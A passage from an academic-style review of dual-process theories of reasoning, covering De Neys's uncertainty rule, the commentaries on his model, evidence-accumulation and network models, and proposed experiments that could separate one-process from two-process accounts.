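- **A cheap check.** Perhaps a little low-effort deliberation is enough to detect the conflict. But if it is enough to find "engineer", the answer never needed much effort, and if it isn't, the person has nothing to compare with "boxer".
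- **A third system.** A separate monitor could compare the two answers, but it would still have to wait for Type 2 processing to produce one of them.
- **Constant deliberation.** If both types of processing always run, as in parallel models, nobody has to decide when to start. People would then spend effort on every trivial problem.
- **No switch.** Perhaps people never start deliberating unless something outside them prompts it or no intuition comes to mind. De Neys calls this coherent, but it leaves unexplained the people who reach the deliberate answer without prompting.

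His own solution is that Type 1 processing produces both "boxer" and "engineer", and the clash between these two intuitions is the prompt.

The argument is good, but it shows only that exclusivity leaves people without a *reliable* internal signal. They may have to manage with an unreliable one. In De Neys's own model, a single weak intuition is enough to start deliberation, even with no rival answer in mind. Someone could therefore doubt "boxer" because it feels shaky, and only then discover "engineer". *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, a commentary by Low, Butterfill and Michael, similarly proposes low processing fluency (the feeling that a problem is hard to process) as the prompt. De Neys answered that this leaves unexplained why a conflict problem feels harder than its matched control. That is a strong reply for well-matched problems, but it doesn't show that the correct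 answer itself makes the problem feel harder, since an unusual number on the screen might have the same effect.

### The uncertainty rule

De Neys proposes a simple rule for when deliberation starts. Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1. The person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it again. De Neys gives no value for the threshold. If it were 0.7, people would deliberate whenever the two strengths differed by less than 0.3:

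| Heuristic intuition | Logical intuition | *U* | First answer | Deliberation? | Likely codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Heuristic | No | 00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Heuristic | Yes | 00 or 01 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Correct | Yes | 11 or 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Correct | No | 11 |

The rule explains why people in the two-response experiments who later changed their answers had been less confident at first, as the two middle rows suggest. It also explains how someone can sense a conflict and do nothing about it. On a no-conflict problem where both cues favour the same answer with a strength of 0.8, *U* is 0.2. On the conflict problem in the top row it is 0.4, so the person is less confident but still doesn't deliberate.

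Once deliberation starts, it changes the strengths of the intuitions. If a person with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 suppresses the weaker intuition to 0.25, *U* falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and deliberation ends. But if the heuristic intuition drops from 0.6 to 0.5 because the person looks for a reason to say "boxer" and finds none, *U* rises to 0.9 and deliberation continues.

On the hybrid model, a change in answers as the time limit gets longer does not prove that people have begun to deliberate. De Neys assumes that an intuition grows, peaks and fades, and that one intuition may appear slightly later than another. The same person could therefore give different answers under a 1-second and a 3-second limit without deliberating in between.

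De Neys presents the model as a first sketch, and several details don't work yet. Two very weak intuitions of equal strength produce as much uncertainty as two very strong ones, which seems wrong to him. He suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths. But *U* would then be 0 whenever a problem triggered only one intuition or none, and he wants people to deliberate in those cases if the intuition is weak or missing.

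Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi, in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, also objected that under De Neys's model, a person who can't resolve a conflict would deliberate forever. In Ackerman's model, people set themselves a time limit and also demand less confidence the longer they think, which in the uncertainty rule would mean a threshold that rises over time. If it rose from 0.7 by 0.02 per second, someone stuck at *U* = 0.8 would stop deliberating after 5 seconds. David Grüning and Joachim Krueger, in *More than two intuitions*, asked what happens when several weak intuitions favour the same answer. If only the strongest intuition for each option counts, a cupcake at 0.8 beats an apple at 0.6. If people add up their intuitions, and the others for the apple are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the apple wins by 1.4 to 0.8. De Neys agreed that only experiments can settle whether people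 compare their strongest intuitions or add them up.

The most serious difficulty is measuring how strong an intuition is. If researchers infer that strength from people's answers, the rule can fit almost any result. To test the rule, they need to vary the strength in advance, for example by making the groups more or less lopsided, and predict who will deliberate.

### Objections to dropping exclusivity

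De Neys's article appeared with 34 commentaries and his reply. Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak objected that dual-process theorists had already abandoned exclusivity, and that they themselves had not assumed it since at least 2000. De Neys agreed that Stanovich and Evans had given it up in papers from 2018 and 2019, but he disputed the earlier date. In 2000, Stanovich and West expected able people to do better on reasoning problems, and De Neys took their reason to be that correct answers required demanding deliberation. He added that his own 2006 work had assumed exclusivity. Each side seems partly right. In 2013 Evans and Stanovich still expected correct answers on the usual laboratory tasks to come from Type 2 processing, and the two-response results count against that expectation.

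Other commentators named tasks that seem to show exclusivity. March, Olson and Gaertner, in *Automatic threat processing shows evidence of exclusivity*, pointed out that people react to threats within milliseconds, which deliberation could never do. De Neys replied that this is the reverse of the exclusivity he disputes, which is the claim that some answers are out of reach of intuition. Low, Butterfill and Michael cited differences between fast and slow ways of working out what other people believe. De Neys answered that even very young children succeed at this intuitively, and that two processes can reach the same answer without sharing all their features.

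He accepts that exclusivity holds when a problem is so unfamiliar that no intuition comes to mind and people can only deliberate.

Roman Feiman objected to the experiments themselves in *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*. He compares them to studying how people walk by shackling weights to their ankles, which teaches the experimenter more about weights than about walking, whether or not people finish the lap. He also takes an example from the history of child psychology. Jean Piaget showed children two equal rows of coins and then spread one row out, and the longer row misled young children. Such a task can underestimate what children know about number.

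By the same reasoning, someone who says "boxer" within 3 seconds may understand proportions intuitively but be swayed more strongly by the stereotype. This supports De Neys's conclusion that intuition can handle base rates. But Feiman also thinks interference experiments cannot show how reasoning develops, which undermines the separate claim that intuitions about logic develop through practice. De Neys replied only that his model also covers problems with one intuition or none. He had already conceded that there is little direct evidence for the practice explanation.

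Of the commentaries, *Illusory intuitions*, by Simon Handley, Omid Ghasemi and Michał Białek, presents the most awkward data for De Neys. In their experiments, matching wording pointed to one answer and logic to another. Matching dominated people's intuitive responses, and logic dominated their deliberate ones. If that result holds up, a form of exclusivity returns for problems where the surface cue gives the wrong answer. De Neys replied that he doubts people across so many fields have picked up cues that only happen to go with the right answer. He thinks it is simpler to suppose that practice gives intuition at least some of the content of the deliberate rule, though he agrees that this needs testing.

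Bago and De Neys had predicted that people would be unable to justify their fast correct answers, and they tested this in their later bat-and-ball studies. De Neys reports that people who gave the correct price at first often struggled to explain it, while those who gave it after deliberating usually could. Intuition and deliberation may therefore produce the same answer but leave people with different knowledge about it.

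### One process that looks like two

Single-process theorists agree that some thinking is fast and easy and some is slow and hard, but they deny that these are different kinds of thinking. Magda Osman argued in *An evaluation of dual-process theories of reasoning* (2004) that the differences are graded, and depend on the quality of the mental representations people reason with and how much control they exert. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Intuitive and deliberate judgments are based on common principles* (2011) that both kinds of judgement follow rules, and that the same rule can underlie either. In a base-rate problem, for example, someone might answer "engineer" by applying the rule "choose the larger group" either intuitively or deliberately.

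These are verbal theories, but evidence-accumulation models turn the same idea into numbers. In these models a person collects noisy evidence for one answer or the other, moment by moment. Let positive totals favour the correct answer and negative totals the heuristic one. Here is an invented example. The total starts at −1, because the stereotype gives the heuristic answer a head start. It then drifts upwards by 1 per second, with random noise whose standard deviation after *t* seconds is √*t*. If a deadline forces an answer at time *t*, the person picks whichever side is ahead, so the chance of a correct answer is

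Φ((*t* − 1)/√*t*).

| Answer forced at | Average total | Standard deviation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | −0.75 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 1 s | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 s | +3 | 2 | 93% |

A single process running at a constant rate can produce a strong bias at 0.25 seconds that almost disappears by 4 seconds. An experimenter who tested people at those two times would see the pattern expected from a fast, biased system and a slow one that corrects it.

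The example also reproduces the response times that dual-process theorists once cited. Suppose there is no deadline, and people answer when the total reaches +2 (correct) or −2 (heuristic). About 86% of answers are then correct. Correct answers take 2.7 seconds on average and heuristic ones 1.0 second, because the total starts closer to the heuristic boundary. People may set the boundaries closer together when told to hurry and farther apart when told to be careful. Accuracy would be 63% with boundaries at ±1.5 and 98% with boundaries at ±3.

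Senne Braem, Leslie Held and colleagues take roughly this view in *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide*. They accept that people monitor their uncertainty, but they propose that someone who feels uncertain changes a setting of the same process, for example by moving the boundary further out to wait for more evidence, rather than calling on a separate system.

Two-response data look like a harder test. In the example, nearly everybody who is wrong at first ends up correct, whereas people in Bago and De Neys's experiments rarely corrected themselves. But a single process can produce that pattern too if people differ. Suppose that 40% of people drift upwards by 1 per second and 60% drift downwards by 1, perhaps because they give the stereotype more weight. Everyone starts at −1, answers first at 3 seconds and gives a final answer at 9:

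| | 11 | 00 | 10 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented single process | 35% | 59% | 1% | 5% |
| Bago and De Neys, base-rate problems | 30% | 57% | 3% | 10% |

Only the data determined the 40% and the size of the drift, so the resemblance is not evidence for the single process. It does show that mostly 11 and 00 answers can arise without separate intuitive and deliberate processes.

In the example, people who change their minds are also less confident at first, if confidence depends on how far the total is from zero. At 3 seconds, the average total is about 0.9 away from zero for the 01 group, 2.4 for the 11 group and 4 for the 00 group. The difference between the 00 and 11 groups doesn't match the experiments, where the two were equally confident. Other settings might fix this, but the models can fail on such details.

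In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay in social decision making*, Fadong Chen and Ian Krajbich (2018) had people choose between ways of dividing money with someone else. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. When people had to wait, the differences shrank. Chen and Krajbich explain this as a starting bias towards whatever a person usually prefers, which matters most when there is little time to gather evidence. This helps to explain an old puzzle about cooperation, because an average over all participants could show that time pressure increases cooperation, reduces it or has no effect, depending on who took part.

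A dual-process theorist may answer that the starting bias is just another name for intuition. Chen and Krajbich partly invite this reading, since they present their model as a way to reconcile the two views. The remaining disagreement is about whether a different kind of processing is needed after the start.

### What response times can't identify

In 2015, Krajbich, Björn Bartling, Todd Hare and Ernst Fehr criticised researchers who call one answer intuitive because people give it faster. This is a reverse inference, from an effect (speed) to one of its possible causes. People are also slow when two options are almost equally attractive. If most participants strongly prefer to share, the few who keep the money may be slow only because they found the choice close. With different payoffs, keeping the money might become the easier and therefore faster choice.

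Pennycook and colleagues accept this point in a published reply but limit its scope. They say that dual-process theorists had long condemned the same mistake, which they call the labelling fallacy. A researcher can compare the same answer to a conflict problem and to its control, instead of comparing two answers to one problem. De Neys and Glumicic found the 5 extra seconds through such a comparison.

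Pennycook and colleagues also cite a result that they think a simple accumulation model handles badly. When the groups changed from 995 and 5 to 700 and 300, the extra time people needed to give the stereotyped answer shrank, but the time they took to give the base-rate answer did not change. The researchers explain this with their three-stage model. Moderate numbers make people less likely to notice a conflict, so more of those who give the stereotyped answer do so quickly. People who give the base-rate answer have to override the stereotype, which is the same in both versions.

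The invented example shows why a single-process model has trouble explaining the result. If moderate numbers halved the drift, from 1 to 0.5 per second, the average time for correct answers would rise from 2.7 to 4.0 seconds, and for heuristic answers from 1.0 to 1.7 seconds. Both times would change, and the time for heuristic answers would change in the wrong direction. A modeller could add assumptions, such as that some people never look at the numbers, but the three-stage model already includes something like this.

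Response times can help to test a theory when an experimenter changes one thing and the theory predicts which times will change, but they can't show which process produced a particular answer.

Sorting people by their choices has similar problems to sorting them by their response times. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, examine the practice in research on moral dilemmas. To infer a person's reasoning from a choice, a researcher must assume that people reason in only two ways, that each way always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants divert a runaway train to save five people and half don't, the split could equally reflect two kinds of reasoning, random choice, or a single kind of reasoning that fails half the time. On reasoning problems, the no-conflict controls offer some protection because they show roughly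 how often people guess or misread.

### The same model for quick and slow choices

If deliberation is a different process from intuition, a model of intuitive choice should fit less well when people deliberate. Forst and Glöckner tested this with 128 people, telling 67 to decide intuitively and 61 to reflect, with no deadline for either group. In each of 60 trials, people chose between two stocks using the predictions of four experts and could see how often each expert had been right before.

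In one trial, the experts had been right 94, 79, 73 and 63 times out of 100. The best expert recommended both stocks, the second recommended only stock B, and the other two recommended only stock A. Different rules lead to different choices here:

- *Take-the-best* follows the best expert who favours one stock over the other, and chooses B.
- *Equal weights* counts recommendations, and chooses A by three to two.
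- *Weighted adding* first subtracts the 50 correct predictions that pure chance would give. The two experts for A then count 23 + 13 = 36 and the one for B counts 29, so it chooses A.

Forst and Glöckner compared these rules with a network model called parallel constraint satisfaction. Each expert and each stock is a point in the network, and recommendations link them. Activation flows both ways along the links, so a stock with more activation also strengthens the experts who favour it. When the network settles, the model chooses the stock with more activation. The number of rounds the network takes to settle predicts the decision time, and the final difference in activation predicts confidence.

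The instructions changed how long people took and how consciously they felt they were deciding, but didn't make them more likely to use step-by-step rules. In both groups, the network model fitted most people best. People who deliberated made better choices, and their decision times and confidence were closer to the model's predictions.

Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, compared more and less reflective people instead of varying the instructions. Their 249 participants took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and made 250 choices from probabilistic information, plus 16 choices between risky options. High scorers chose more rationally, but the same network model best explained the choices of high and low scorers. Glöckner and Jekel conclude that reflective people use the same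 process more efficiently and consistently.

Neither study had a cue that tempted people towards a wrong answer, as "strong" does in the boxer problem, and all four experts were relevant. Glöckner and Jekel chose such tasks deliberately, but dual-process theorists mainly claim that Type 2 processing is needed to resist a misleading intuition. The studies are therefore good evidence that careful thinking doesn't have to be a different process, but they provide little evidence about what people do when they override a bias.

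The network model also isn't purely a single-process theory, because deliberation starts when the network fails to reach a coherent enough state, and helps by checking and correcting the network's input. Glöckner and Jekel call this an integrated dual-process model. It differs less from De Neys's uncertainty rule than the labels suggest, since in both a person deliberates when the automatic process has not clearly favoured one answer.

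### Counting the dimensions

Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes asked how many underlying quantities are needed to explain people's judgements, without modelling how a decision unfolds in time. Their method builds on state-trace analysis. For example, researchers might ask some people whether a conclusion *necessarily* follows and others whether it is *plausible*. If both judgements depend on a single quantity, such as how strong the argument seems, anything that raises one should not lower the other.

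Suppose people judge argument P necessary 60% of the time and plausible 85% of the time, and argument Q necessary 40% of the time and plausible 80% of the time. The arguments differ by 20 points on necessity but only 5 on plausibility. A single quantity can explain this dissociation, because P scores higher on both questions and the two kinds of judgement may increase with that quantity at different rates. Researchers have nevertheless often taken such dissociations as a sign of two processes. If P were judged plausible only 70% of the time, it would score higher than Q on necessity but lower on plausibility, and a single quantity could not explain both results.

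In *Are there two processes in reasoning?* (2018), Stephens, Dunn and Hayes applied a more general form of this test to three sets of data. They rejected every two-dimensional model the data could test. The only model they did not reject had a single dimension of argument strength and separate standards for "necessary" and "plausible". In related experiments, reported in *The dimensionality of reasoning* (2018), Hayes, Stephens and colleagues also varied memory load and decision time. Less time made people less sensitive to validity, as in the 2005 experiment on belief bias, but one dimension was still enough to explain the results.

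This is a strong argument against treating every effect of time pressure as evidence for two processes, but a weaker one for a single process. Two processes could both contribute to a single feeling of argument strength, and a test that finds no reversal may have lacked the conditions that would produce one. People can also deliberate about plausibility, so judging it is not the same as thinking intuitively.

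In their commentary on De Neys, *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, Hayes, Stephens and Dunn see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation. They would treat reasoning as a decision based on several cues. De Neys answers that whether there is one process or two is neither a tractable nor an important question, because a single-process theorist must also explain when people stop and when they think longer. He is right that both sides must explain this. But the number of processes still matters for the deadline method, because a deadline can separate two kinds of thinking only if a dual-process view is correct.

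### What data would separate the two families

The most useful data would show how a person's leaning changes from moment to moment. In an accumulation model with a fixed drift, a person who starts biased towards the heuristic answer and drifts towards the correct one becomes steadily more accurate. Accuracy would change differently if people started with no bias and the stereotype lowered the total by 1 per second for the first second, after which the total rose by 1 per second. With the same noise as before, accuracy would start at 50%, fall to 16% at 1 second, return to 50% at 2 seconds and reach 84% at 4 seconds. No fixed starting point and drift can produce a fall well below 50% followed by a rise above it.

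Researchers could look for this dip with the response-signal method. Finding it would show that the evidence changed direction, which is consistent with the default-interventionist order. It would not show two kinds of processing, because people might use the same mechanism to collect evidence about the stereotype first and the numbers later. Cho and colleagues make a similar point about the order in which people consider information.

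Asking participants to remember a pattern of dots during the task could distinguish between these two possibilities. If the early fall comes from Type 1 processing and the later rise from Type 2 processing, this memory load should flatten the rise but leave the fall unchanged. If one mechanism produces both, there is no particular reason to expect the fall to be unaffected. The same people would have to do the task with and without the load, since a small difference in reading speed between groups could move the dip.

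Researchers could also test whether the kind of training that produces more correct first answers produces fewer correct final answers. Suppose one kind gives 60% correct answers both under a deadline and without one, while another gives 40% under a deadline and 75% without one. This reversal would rule out the simplest single-process accounts, which explain answers with a single quantity. It would not rule out more flexible ones such as accumulation models, because one kind of training might change the starting point and the other the drift.

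For those, the fairest test would be to fit a hybrid model and an accumulation model to answers, response times and confidence at some deadlines, and then predict the results at other deadlines and under cognitive load. The problems would have to include misleading cues, which those in the two network studies lacked. Each side would also have to state beforehand what load and extra time can change, because either kind of model can explain almost any single deadline result afterwards.
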